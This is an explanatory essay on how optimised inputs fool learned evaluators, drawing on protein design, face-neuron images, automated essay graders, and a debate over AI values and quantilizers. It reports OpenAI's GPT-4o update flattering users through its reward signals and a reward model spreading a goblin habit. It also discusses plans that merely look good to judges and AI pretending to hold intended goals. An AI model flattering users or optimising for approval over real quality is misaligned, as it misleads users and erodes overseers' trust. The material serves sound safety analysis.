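| Ensembles | About as good as the linear model | Most did not bind, though the cautious ensemble produced some weak binders with 20 mutations |

With the right evaluator, designs with up to five times as many mutations as any training example were thus true extremes. Gelman and colleagues ran an earlier and much smaller test that fits this pattern, in *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data*. Of five GB1 designs with 10 to 50 mutations, only the one with 10 was soluble.

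A test on existing measurements would have favoured the wrong evaluator for design. Fahlberg and colleagues also had binding data for 121,174 versions of GB1 with four mutations. The graph network was the best at finding the true top 100 among them, and the linear model predicted binding less well than the other evaluators. In the design test, however, the linear model was far better than the graph network. Design gives an evaluator more chances to be wrong, because there are about 2 × 10²³ versions of GB1 with 10 mutations and a search can find the few that a flexible network overrates most.

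Such errors differ from one network to the next. Fahlberg and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks on the same data with different starting weights. The networks agreed closely on variants with up to two mutations, but with more mutations their predictions diverged and reached values too extreme to be real. Taking the median of the 100 predictions therefore cancels many of these errors. The linear model is less flexible and so less prone to them, and the mutations in its designs were all beneficial on their own.

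The false extremes that folded but didn't bind probably arose because most mutations that destroy GB1's binding do so by unfolding it. Many more positions keep the protein folded than touch the antibody. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that the convolutional and graph networks therefore learned general rules of folding and gave too little weight to the binding site. One of the graph network's designs, with 40 mutations, appeared on the yeast surface at more than twice the level of natural GB1 but did not bind the antibody.

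How well designs work also depends on the protein. *Machine Learning: Lighting up protein design*, a commentary from 2022, describes a study in which Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues measured tens of thousands of variants of green fluorescent proteins and trained a neural network on the results. The network's designs worked better for one natural protein than for two of its relatives.

Arcadia Science's *Efficient GFP variant design with a simple neural network ensemble* (2025) used an ensemble of convolutional networks to predict the brightness of 1,000 randomly mutated versions of a fluorescent protein, and combined these predictions with laboratory tests. Choosing among 1,000 random candidates involves far less optimisation pressure than the GB1 searches, which could examine about 25 million candidates for a single evaluator and distance (500 runs of up to 50,000 steps each).

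### Staying near known sequences

Fahlberg and colleagues limited the search by fixing the number of mutations. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, instead limited it with a prior, which also reflects how plausible a protein is.

1. Train a generative model on known sequences. This gives the prior p0(x), the probability of each sequence x. Start the search with a copy of this model, q(x).
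2. Draw a batch of sequences from q and let the evaluator predict their property, such as brightness.
3. Set a threshold at a chosen percentile of these predictions, and never lower it in later rounds.
4. Give each sequence the weight (p0(x)/q(x)) × P(x), where P(x) is the evaluator's probability that the sequence exceeds the threshold.
5. Retrain q on the weighted sequences and return to step 2.

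Suppose sequence A has a 90% chance of exceeding the threshold, but the search model now produces it 100 times as often as the prior would. Its weight is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Sequence B has a 30% chance but is equally common under both models, so its weight is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. B therefore counts about 33 times as much as A in the next round.

The search approaches a distribution proportional to p0(x) · P(x). This resembles the tilting formula, except that P(x) can't exceed 1, however high the predicted value. This cap still gives less protection as the threshold rises. Suppose the predictions have a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and an ordinary sequence has a predicted value of 0. Its chance of exceeding a threshold of 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million. A false extreme with a predicted value of 10 is almost certain to exceed that threshold, so its odds relative to the ordinary sequence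 rise by a factor of about 3.5 million. With a threshold of 10, they rise by a factor of about 7 × 10²². A prior that makes false extremes a billion times rarer would outweigh the first increase but not the second.

Brookes and colleagues tested the new method on simulated brightness. They trained a model on real measurements of fluorescent proteins and treated its predictions as the true brightness. They trained the evaluators on only 5,000 sequences, all from the dimmest fifth of the data. With the three search methods that had no prior, the brightness predicted by the evaluators rose while the simulated brightness stayed low. The new method reached the highest simulated brightness of the eight methods tested.

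The judge in this experiment is also a trained model, though of a different type from the evaluators. Like other searches with a prior, the method would give almost no weight to a true extreme that is very different from all known proteins.

### Training the evaluator to score its own optima lower

In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) change the evaluator instead of the search. During training, they repeatedly look for inputs that the partly trained evaluator scores highly and lower those scores.

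1. Take a training example x with its measured value y.
2. Starting from x, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current evaluator f. Call the result x′.
3. Adjust the evaluator's weights to reduce (f(x) − y)² + α · (f(x′) − f(x)).
4. Repeat with other examples until training ends.
5. Start from the best known example and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the finished evaluator.

The first term in step 3 keeps the evaluator accurate on the training data. The second lowers the score of the input that the search found and raises the score of the example where the search began. False extremes keep their high scores if α is too small, and the search can't leave the training data if α is too large. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically so that the inputs found score, on average, at most a fixed amount above the training examples.

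They proved that, with a large enough α, the average score of the inputs found this way is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true property changes at a limited rate and uses an idealised description of how neural networks learn. The result applies only to the average, so individual inputs can still be overrated, and it does not cover searches that go much further than 50 steps.

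Unlike retraining on fooling images, this method doesn't require anyone to check whether the inputs it finds are bad. It lowers the scores of both true and false extremes, so it produces fewer false extremes but misses some true ones. The lowered scores are less of a problem for gradient ascent, which needs only the direction of improvement, not the right values.

Trabucco and colleagues compared methods on seven design tasks. The table gives the results for the three tasks with biological sequences. Each task uses a different scale.

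| Task | Best known example | Ordinary evaluator | Conservative evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Short DNA sequence that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.945 |
| Longer DNA sequence that increases protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.699 |

Both evaluators led to better sequences than the best known ones, and they differed by no more than the variation between runs. The conservative evaluator helped mainly with robots. In designing the body of a four-legged robot, the ordinary evaluator led to a score of 0.293, well below the 0.565 of the best known design. The conservative evaluator was the only one to beat the best known example on all seven tasks.

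These results probably understate how often the designs fail, because each method submitted 128 designs and only the best one counted. If one design in 50 were good, a set of 128 would still contain at least one good design 92% of the time. The researchers used simulations, trained models or existing data as the judges, and did not have any of the designs made.

The closest laboratory evidence on conservative scoring comes from the GB1 study's cautious ensemble, which Fahlberg and colleagues considered the best strategy overall. With 5 or 10 mutations, however, the median prediction of the same kind of networks did about as well, so averaging may explain most of the benefit.

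### Images optimised for brain cells

A brain cell that responds to faces can be treated as an evaluator, with its firing rate as the score. There are two ways to find the image it responds to most. One is to train a network to predict the cell's responses, search for the image with the highest prediction, and show that image to the animal. Bashivan and colleagues and Walker and colleagues did this in 2019, and their images drove visual cells past their response to natural images. The other way is to search on the living cell itself, which is what a method called XDream does:

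1. A generator network draws a set of images, which at first look like noise.
2. The researchers show them to a monkey and record how strongly the cell fires.
3. A program keeps the images with the strongest responses and combines and alters them to make the next set.
4. The cycle repeats until the responses are strong.

The generator can draw many things besides realistic objects, so it is a much weaker prior than a network that produces only photorealistic faces.

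In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used XDream to test whether face cells respond to faces as such or to visual features that faces usually have. They counted a cell as a face cell if its average response to faces was more than three times its response to other objects. The 39 images evolved for such cells activated them about as strongly as photographs of faces. One cell fired 26 more spikes a second than at rest for human faces, 18 more for monkey faces and 64 more for its evolved images.

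People did not see faces in these images. In separate experiments, participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and either said whether it contained a face or rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5.

| Images | Answered "yes, a face" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
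| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The second row is a control, in which Bardon and colleagues had the generator reproduce photographs of faces as closely as it could. Most people still recognised them, so the generator's style explains only part of the low ratings. When participants described the images evolved for face cells in one word of their choice, 14% of their answers were "monkey" and 4% were "face".

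Across natural images, the cells' responses followed the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.44 for face cells. The correlation held even among images of objects, where a higher rating meant only a slight resemblance to a face. The evolved images broke this pattern, drawing very strong responses but low ratings. If the target property is looking like a face to people, this is extremal Goodhart in a biological evaluator, although the same images are highly successful if the target is the cell's own response.

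The comparison is imperfect because the cells belonged to monkeys and the raters were human. Monkeys might find the images more face-like than people do, although people gave photographs of monkey faces ratings of at least 3. Bardon and colleagues also point out that the brain may recognise faces from the activity of many cells together, and an image that strongly activates one cell might have little effect on the others.

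### Why some optima transfer to the real system

The GB1 designs nearly always worked with 5 or 10 mutations, but rarely with more. A constant risk per mutation can't explain this sudden drop. If each mutation had a 0.5% chance of ruining the protein, 95% of designs would work with 10 mutations, 90% with 20 and 78% with 50.

Later mutations must therefore be riskier than early ones. A search can use the mutations with the best measured effects first, but it has to accept less certain ones as the required number grows. The number of possible interactions also grows. Ten mutations form 120 groups of three, while 50 form 19,600, and the training data contain no measurements of any such group. Some designs with 50 mutations may also have had fairly low evaluator scores, because the search had to make 50 changes even if the evaluator's highest-scoring design had fewer.

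XDream avoids this problem because it measures the real cell's response in every round. Errors in a trained model can't distort its scores, although it may occasionally select an image because of random variation in the cell's firing. Protein engineers have long used a similar procedure called directed evolution: they mutate a protein, measure the variants and continue with the best ones. Each round requires a new laboratory experiment, whereas a search on a trained evaluator can examine millions of candidates before anyone makes a protein.

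Even a measurement in every round guarantees success only for the quantity measured. The evolved images produce extreme firing rates but are not extremely face-like. The best GB1 designs have a milder version of this problem: they gave a stronger binding signal than natural GB1, but the antibody concentration at which binding reached half its maximum, the usual measure of affinity, was not significantly different. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the experiment behind the training data partly measured how slowly the antibody detaches, and that the evaluators learned to predict this instead of affinity.

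## What has happened to evaluators in use

Once an evaluator's scores decide a grade or steer a model's training, it starts to receive inputs optimised to score well. The best-documented cases come from essay grading and the training of ChatGPT. These cases show that evaluators fail outside the laboratory, and some show the consequences, but they can't establish how often evaluators fail because people report only the failures they notice. It is also hard to prove that the evaluator was the only cause, since several things usually change at once in a system that is in use.

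### Top marks for nonsense

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and uses a program called e-rater to score its essays. E-rater measures features such as the number of grammatical errors and the length and rarity of the words, then adds them up with weights that ETS fitted to human raters' scores. The feature for organisation is the logarithm of the number of sections in the essay, and the feature for development is the logarithm of their average length. The number of sections times their average length is the total length, so the two features add up to the logarithm of the essay's length. If they had equal weights, their combined contribution to the score would depend only on length.

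In 2014, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three students built a program to exploit such features. Their BABEL generator takes up to three keywords and produces about 500 words of fluent nonsense, such as "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that they needed only four weekly meetings and relied largely on a published description of e-rater's features. All four grading programs they could access gave its output high scores.

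Perelman submitted BABEL essays to an online GRE practice service that uses e-rater. To make longer essays, he generated two from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs. His web page *BABEL Generator* lists the lengths and scores (out of 6) of 38 essays, which the table groups by length.

| Length | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–949 words | 0 | 10 | 2 |
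| 950–999 words | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The longer essays were no more meaningful than the short ones, so length probably explains most of the difference. One 1,071-word essay got no score because it exceeded the limit.

These are clear false extremes, but they would probably gain little in the real GRE, where a human rater also scores each essay and ETS normally discards e-rater's score if the two scores are far apart. Perelman says that no student could use BABEL in an exam. He built it to show that students could raise their scores by learning long words and padding their essays.

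### The detector built by ETS

Researchers at ETS repeated the test on a much larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) scored 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions, and most received a 4 or 5. A newer version of e-rater, with added features for coherence and grammar, gave somewhat lower scores on most of the tasks, but Cahill and colleagues still considered the scores much higher than deserved.

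They attribute this to e-rater being a linear regression, which uses each feature's value whether or not that value is normal. BABEL's essays used such rare words that their values for the vocabulary feature did not overlap with those of real essays. E-rater still applied its usual weights, extrapolating beyond its training examples.

Cahill and colleagues then trained a forest of decision trees on the same features to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. Among 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90. Human raters had given one of these a score of 2, and the rest a 1 or no valid score. ETS's remedy was to send flagged essays to a human rater.

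The detector does not change e-rater's scores, and it recognises only nonsense produced in one way. Perelman calls it a solution to a problem that does not exist, because he sees the real danger as students who use the same tricks in moderation. Cahill and colleagues agree that an essay that mixes some nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to detect. The image classifiers retrained on fooling images were similarly limited because they learned to recognise a drawing style.

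The benefit of the moderate tricks is less certain. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 ETS experiment in which Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

Some students write to suit the grading program. In *Essay Grading Goes Digital* (Manzo, 2017), 12- and 13-year-olds in California found that an online grader gave higher scores to essays with predictable words and phrases, whatever their quality. They called writing this way "schmoozing". Their teacher also read some of the essays, which limited the damage. There is less protection where a computer grades alone. This is how the vast majority of essays in Utah's state tests are graded, according to KQED's *More States Opting to Robo Grade Student Essays by Computer*.

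Perelman also cites a 2012 ETS study in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher than human raters did. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggested that coaching schools there might have students memorise long passages. In that case, e-rater would reward the passages' good grammar and structure, while a human rater might notice that they were slightly off topic.

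### Essays written by language models

Language models have since made it easy to produce text with the features that e-rater scores highly. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 200 essays each. Professional GRE raters scored them without knowing that some came from AI. The table gives average scores for four of the models.

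| Language model | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (2024) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater also overrated the other six models' essays, by 0.48 to 0.69 points. The error was larger than average at the top of the scale, where e-rater gave 31.5% of GPT-4o's essays a 6 and the human raters gave 6.5% that score.

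Nobody had optimised these essays for e-rater. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that people who write clean, well-organised prose usually also reason well, so e-rater could use the prose as a sign of the reasoning. A language model can produce such prose around a shallow argument. Hao, a research director at ETS, says the results show that e-rater's assumptions no longer hold, not that e-rater is flawed. This fits extremal Goodhart, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. He recommends detecting AI-written essays where AI is not allowed, and giving more weight to evidence and reasoning. The problem mainly affects unsupervised assignments, since supervised exams can keep AI out.

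### Essay graders in 2026

Older automated graders are still widely used. Texas introduced one in December 2023 for written answers in its school tests, after training it on thousands of answers that people had graded. It scores about three-quarters of the answers. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, it sends an answer to a human grader if the score falls between two marks or the language is unfamiliar, which gives some protection against errors on answers unlike those it was trained on.

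Texas schools can ask for a human to rescore an answer. In spring 2026 they made 64,489 such requests for reading tests, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests but less than 0.5% of all written answers. Computers had originally given 58% of the scores that were raised, and people had given the rest. Computers score most answers to begin with, so the 58% figure does not show that they underrate answers more often than people do.

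In Texas, rescoring a test can raise its score but never lower it (Longview News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). The reviews can therefore reveal answers that the program scored too low, but not ones it scored too high, and they provide no evidence on whether students tailor their writing to the program. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 resubmitted tests got higher scores, which changed seven students' results from fail to pass. Some of the seven no longer had to take a remedial English class. The state's education agency estimates that grading everything by hand would cost an extra $15 to 20 million a year.

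Large language models now supplement the older systems, according to the Center for Assessment (2026), and seem to resist some of the tricks that worked on those systems. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a grader in which GPT-5 models detect signs of skills such as collaboration and a regression turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The 545 answers averaged 3.11. Repeating each answer in full lowered the average to 2.82, whereas the same trick had raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale in an earlier test of a different neural grader. With the GPT-5 grader, restating the scenario had almost no effect, and off-topic answers lost many points.

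One addition, a stock sentence about approaching the situation respectfully and without judgement, did raise the average score to 3.28. Walsh and Ivan did not test several such sentences together or search for the additions that would raise the score most. They also work for the company that developed the grader, so an independent search would be a stronger test.

Language models can also underrate excellent work. *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, reports on a study led by the University of Cambridge in which versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini graded 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The models tended to score essays that lecturers had marked 75 a few points lower, and essays marked 50 a few points higher. They also gave more credit than the lecturers did for length, wide vocabulary and complex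 sentences. A university that relied on such grades would miss some of its best essays, and students could raise their marks by padding.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

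OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

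Adding a new signal can reverse a preference even if the old signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and user feedback 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.74. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. OpenAI has not given the real weights in either account.

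The checks before the release failed partly because they resembled the reward. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small number of users, with measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the users seemed to like it. People who reward flattery during training will probably also reward it in such a trial, so the trial was not an independent check on the evaluator. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

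The evidence that user feedback played a role is OpenAI's own judgement, which it calls an early assessment. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. Its account doesn't compare the model with one trained without the feedback signal, plot true quality against score to check for over-optimisation, or estimate how many users were harmed.

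OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version. It promised to add tests for flattery, to take testers' impressions more seriously and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings are good.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* notes that some users saw a further rise with GPT-5.4.

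OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared training answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the data sets. This links the habit to the evaluator more directly than anything in the GPT-4o account. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the words, because the answers containing them may also have been more playful in other ways, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Replacing the words with plainer ones in the same answers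 and scoring them again would show whether the words themselves raised the scores, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

The habit also spread beyond the setting where OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks reusing the models' answers as training examples reinforced the habit, and it found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become more common too.

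OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures in Codex, its programming assistant.

The goblins did little harm, and the answers remained readable, unlike the gibberish that an unrestrained search can find. But OpenAI needed several months and several models to trace the habit, even though anyone could spot it by counting a single word. A reward for something less visible, such as sounding more certain than the evidence allows, could go unnoticed for much longer.

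## The dispute over the most face-like image and learned human values

The reward for goblins did little harm because it only influenced how a chatbot phrased its answers. A dispute that began in the early 2000s concerns evaluators that would have far more influence, because a powerful AI system would act on the scores they gave to plans or whole futures. Since 2022, part of the dispute has been about the image that a trained evaluator would score as most face-like.

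### Smiling faces as a goal

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose basic motive would be love for all people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recogniser into more intelligent machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy. The recogniser is an evaluator whose target property is human happiness.

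In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls objecting that such a machine, once superintelligent, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, and "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" would certainly not fool them.

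Hibbard's reply about accuracy does not directly address the objection, which is about the input that scores highest. Developers could train the evaluator to reject smiley faces by labelling them "not happy", but a search might then find a different wrong image that scores highly. This happened when Nguyen and colleagues retrained digit classifiers on fooling images. Yudkowsky claims more broadly that the hard part is communicating the boundaries of a category such as "good", because no set of training examples can fully define them.

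He compared Hibbard's idea to the early hope that a neural network could learn chess from winning and losing sequences of moves. One participant in the later discussion said this comparison has aged badly, because the chess program AlphaZero learns in much this way from games against itself. Another replied that such programs also depend on searching ahead. Chess also has the advantage that every game ends in a result. If the program overrates a position, it will steer towards it, lose the game, and so produce a training example that corrects the error. An evaluator of human futures gets no such correction until the future it rated has happened.

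People also disagree about what Yudkowsky was claiming. Some of his defenders say that he never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. It would know that people don't want molecular smiley faces, but its goal would still be a high score from the evaluator. On this reading, the evaluator must learn human values well enough while developers can still change the system's goals. Modern AI systems learned many complicated human concepts while they were still incompetent at other tasks, which is more encouraging than many people expected in 2008. But an evaluator that recognises a concept in ordinary cases may still score extreme examples incorrectly.

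### Faces without noses

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a goal that leaves out just one component could lead to a worthless future. If the goal omitted boredom, for example, the preferred future might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that one could call human faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet networks trained on photographs don't leave out the nose. She shows eight computer-generated faces, not selected for quality, that all look normal. She recalls only one bad result from the website that generated them, a person whose face was neon green goo.

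Grace argues that leaving out a component is the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing from memory, or a person makes when trying to write down human values. She thinks a system trained on many examples is more likely to get every component slightly wrong. She doubts that such small errors would be catastrophic, and says she can't describe a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to every outcome) that is very close to a human one but would lead to disaster.

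Grace also argues that an AI system's values need not match human values perfectly. People's values differ, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Leaving the future to an AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other people. She admits that nobody knows how close the match must be. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goal, since its real goal could be almost anything.

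The argument depends on what "close" means. Ronny Fernandez, who found this part of Grace's essay convincing, suggested a measure in a recorded conversation with the forecaster Ege Erdil. He proposed judging how close two people's values are by how much worse one person would rate the other's ideal future than their own. Erdil expected the difference to be large even between himself and Fernandez.

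This measure can be large even when the average error is tiny. Suppose a million possible futures have true values between 0 and 1, with the best at 1. An evaluator scores all of them correctly except a worthless one, which it scores at 2. Its average error is two millionths. A system that picks a future at random will almost never encounter the error, but a system that picks the future with the highest score will always choose the worthless one.

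### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to Grace on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Grace's faces were sampled from a generator, and nobody had searched for the most face-like image possible. An AI system that tries to achieve as much value as it can is more like such a search than like a face generator.

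Nobody seems to have published a maximally face-like image, so Soares was posing a challenge in his reply rather than reporting a finding. Some readers, however, took him to mean that people had already found such images and that they looked monstrous.

The phrase "maximally facelike" is also ambiguous. One participant took it to mean the most probable face according to a generator. The participant used StyleGAN2, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a face. Each number comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. From that list, StyleGAN2 produced an ordinary face.

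This is a modest point in the generator's favour, because the list of zeros is an unusual input. Random lists of 512 numbers nearly always lie about √512, or 22.6, away from it. But the face is a typical one, and the procedure does not select for more of the property than ordinary faces have. A critic illustrated the difference with essays. The most probable text according to a language model is a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length, and neither is the best essay.

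### Generators that sample

Grace's defenders answered that Soares had the wrong kind of system in mind. Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, until the result resembles a random draw from its training images. A classifier can guide the process if every step also moves the picture in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. With a guidance weight of w, the pictures approximately follow

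p(x) ∝ p0(x) · p(face|x)^w,

where p0 is the prior. This is the tilting formula with the logarithm of the confidence as the score and β = 1/w.

Suppose the classifier gives an ordinary portrait a 90% probability of being a face and gives a grotesque image 99.99%, but the grotesque image is a million times rarer under the prior. At w = 1, the portrait is still about 900,000 times as likely as the grotesque image. At w = 10, it is about 350,000 times as likely, and the two become equally likely only at w = 131. Using more computing power to draw the image does not raise w, so a better generator makes pictures more realistic without making them more extreme.

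A planner could work in the same way, with a model of realistic plans in place of the model of realistic images, and an evaluator of outcomes in place of the classifier. One defender argued that such a planner would typically fail by producing the equivalent of a perfectly realistic picture of a skeleton when the user had asked for a happy person, rather than the equivalent of a grotesque face. This would happen if the planner became much better than the evaluator, so the defender proposed to keep retraining the two together and to test the system in simulations first.

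The same defender noted that networks surpassed people at recognising images years before other networks could draw realistic ones. If plans are like images in this respect, judging them may be easier than inventing them. However, those recognition results come from ordinary photographs, not from fooling images.

Grace gives a separate reason to expect systems that do not maximise. A machine could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules for different situations, without ever searching for new ways to make the house tidier. Such a system achieves a goal in familiar circumstances but does not tend to take every opportunity to pursue it. If maximisers are hard to control, their users will suffer small failures long before any catastrophe, and many will prefer to buy more predictable systems. Grace adds that buyers will still accept more risk than is good for society, because other people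 bear some of the harm.

### The price of realism

Soares's supporters reply that people want more from advanced AI than typical results. Someone who wants a really good essay needs a reliable way to tell which essays are good, not just the ability to produce many ordinary ones. The same is true of someone who wants a medical treatment that nobody has found yet. To get results better than the examples, a system has to choose among candidates using some estimate of quality, so the evaluator's errors start to affect what it chooses.

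A prior reduces those errors by favouring typical results. This does little harm with portraits, because a good portrait is also a typical one. But many good futures would seem strange today, and a prior strong enough to exclude strange failures would exclude them too. Grace's defenders answered that a planner could also learn from plans tried out in a simulated world, not just from past human actions, so that new kinds of plans become typical. This moves part of the problem into the simulation, where a plan may succeed only because it exploits an error in the simulated world.

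One of the defenders also conceded that existing diffusion planners show the trade-off. Stronger guidance produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

A critic of the analogy made a testable prediction about a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except those that contain faces. If a classifier then guided the model towards faces, the critic expected that good faces would be very difficult or impossible to get, and that the results would look weird and nightmarish. Faces would lie outside the model's prior, as a new kind of good future would, so the evaluator would have to provide what the prior lacks.

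The prediction might be wrong for a suitable evaluator. Robust classifiers have produced recognisable pictures without any learned prior, and so has CLIP when the search adjusted several resolutions at once. Success could be hard to interpret if statues, cartoons or monkeys remained in the training images, because the prior would then contain something very similar to a face.

### When the judge is fooled as well

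Erdil raised a different objection, that people are much better at judging pictures of faces than plans or futures. They can tell almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, so they can notice nearly every mistake a face generator makes. If developers trained an evaluator of plans on human verdicts, it would learn which plans seem good to people, and some of these would turn out badly.

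Fernandez gave the example of a machine that has to keep a diamond safe in a room. The diamond can be gone even when everything a person can check suggests that it is still there. Pictures of faces don't raise a comparable problem, because being face-like just means looking like a face to people.

The objection holds even if the evaluator agrees with people about every possible input. If 10 of a million candidate plans solve a hard problem and 1,000 others only seem to, an evaluator that reproduces human verdicts perfectly gives all 1,010 the top score. A random choice among them solves the problem about 1% of the time. Selecting plans for how good they look is enough to cause this, even if the AI system does not intend to deceive anyone.

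One critic concluded that deceiving the judges has to be at least as hard as doing the task, because otherwise a search for plans that the judges approve of will tend to find the deception first. This condition is easy to meet for a sudoku puzzle, where a false solution takes seconds to expose however much effort went into disguising it. It is harder to meet for a plan to reform a country's economy, because a bad plan might look excellent for years.

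Erdil also pointed out that if one in a million pictures from a face generator is horrible, nobody suffers much, and the developers can use it to improve the model. But good average performance doesn't protect people when a single decision can cause unlimited damage. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day with an error rate of one in a million will make a mistake about every 100 days.

Erdil objected to Grace's analogy, not to her optimism. He was less worried about an AI catastrophe than she was, for reasons of his own.

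### Choosing from the top without maximising

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a compromise between sampling and maximising. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by an evaluator's score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 1%. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of sampling from that distribution. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely.

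The guarantee weakens as one demands better results. In the following table, the quality of harmless plans is normally distributed, and the evaluator scores them correctly. One plan in 100 million is disastrous but scores higher than any harmless plan.

| Share to pick from | Average quality of the harmless plans picked, in standard deviations | Chance of picking a disastrous plan |
|---|---|---|
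| All plans | 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.0001% | 4.9 | 1 in 100 |
| Top 0.000001% | – | Practically certain |

Choosing from the top 0.0001% of plans instead of the top 1% less than doubles the quality but makes disaster 10,000 times as likely. The guarantee also applies to each choice separately, so the risk adds up over many choices. A system that picks 1,000 plans a day from the top 1% would pick a disastrous one about every three years.

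Erdil mentions another known weakness of quantilizers. A person might try to build a machine that maximises a score, and this action would probably rank high, so a quantilizer could pick it. The resulting machine would lack the quantilizer's restraint. The mathematical guarantee would still hold, but it would offer little protection because an action with terrible consequences would already be fairly common in the base distribution.

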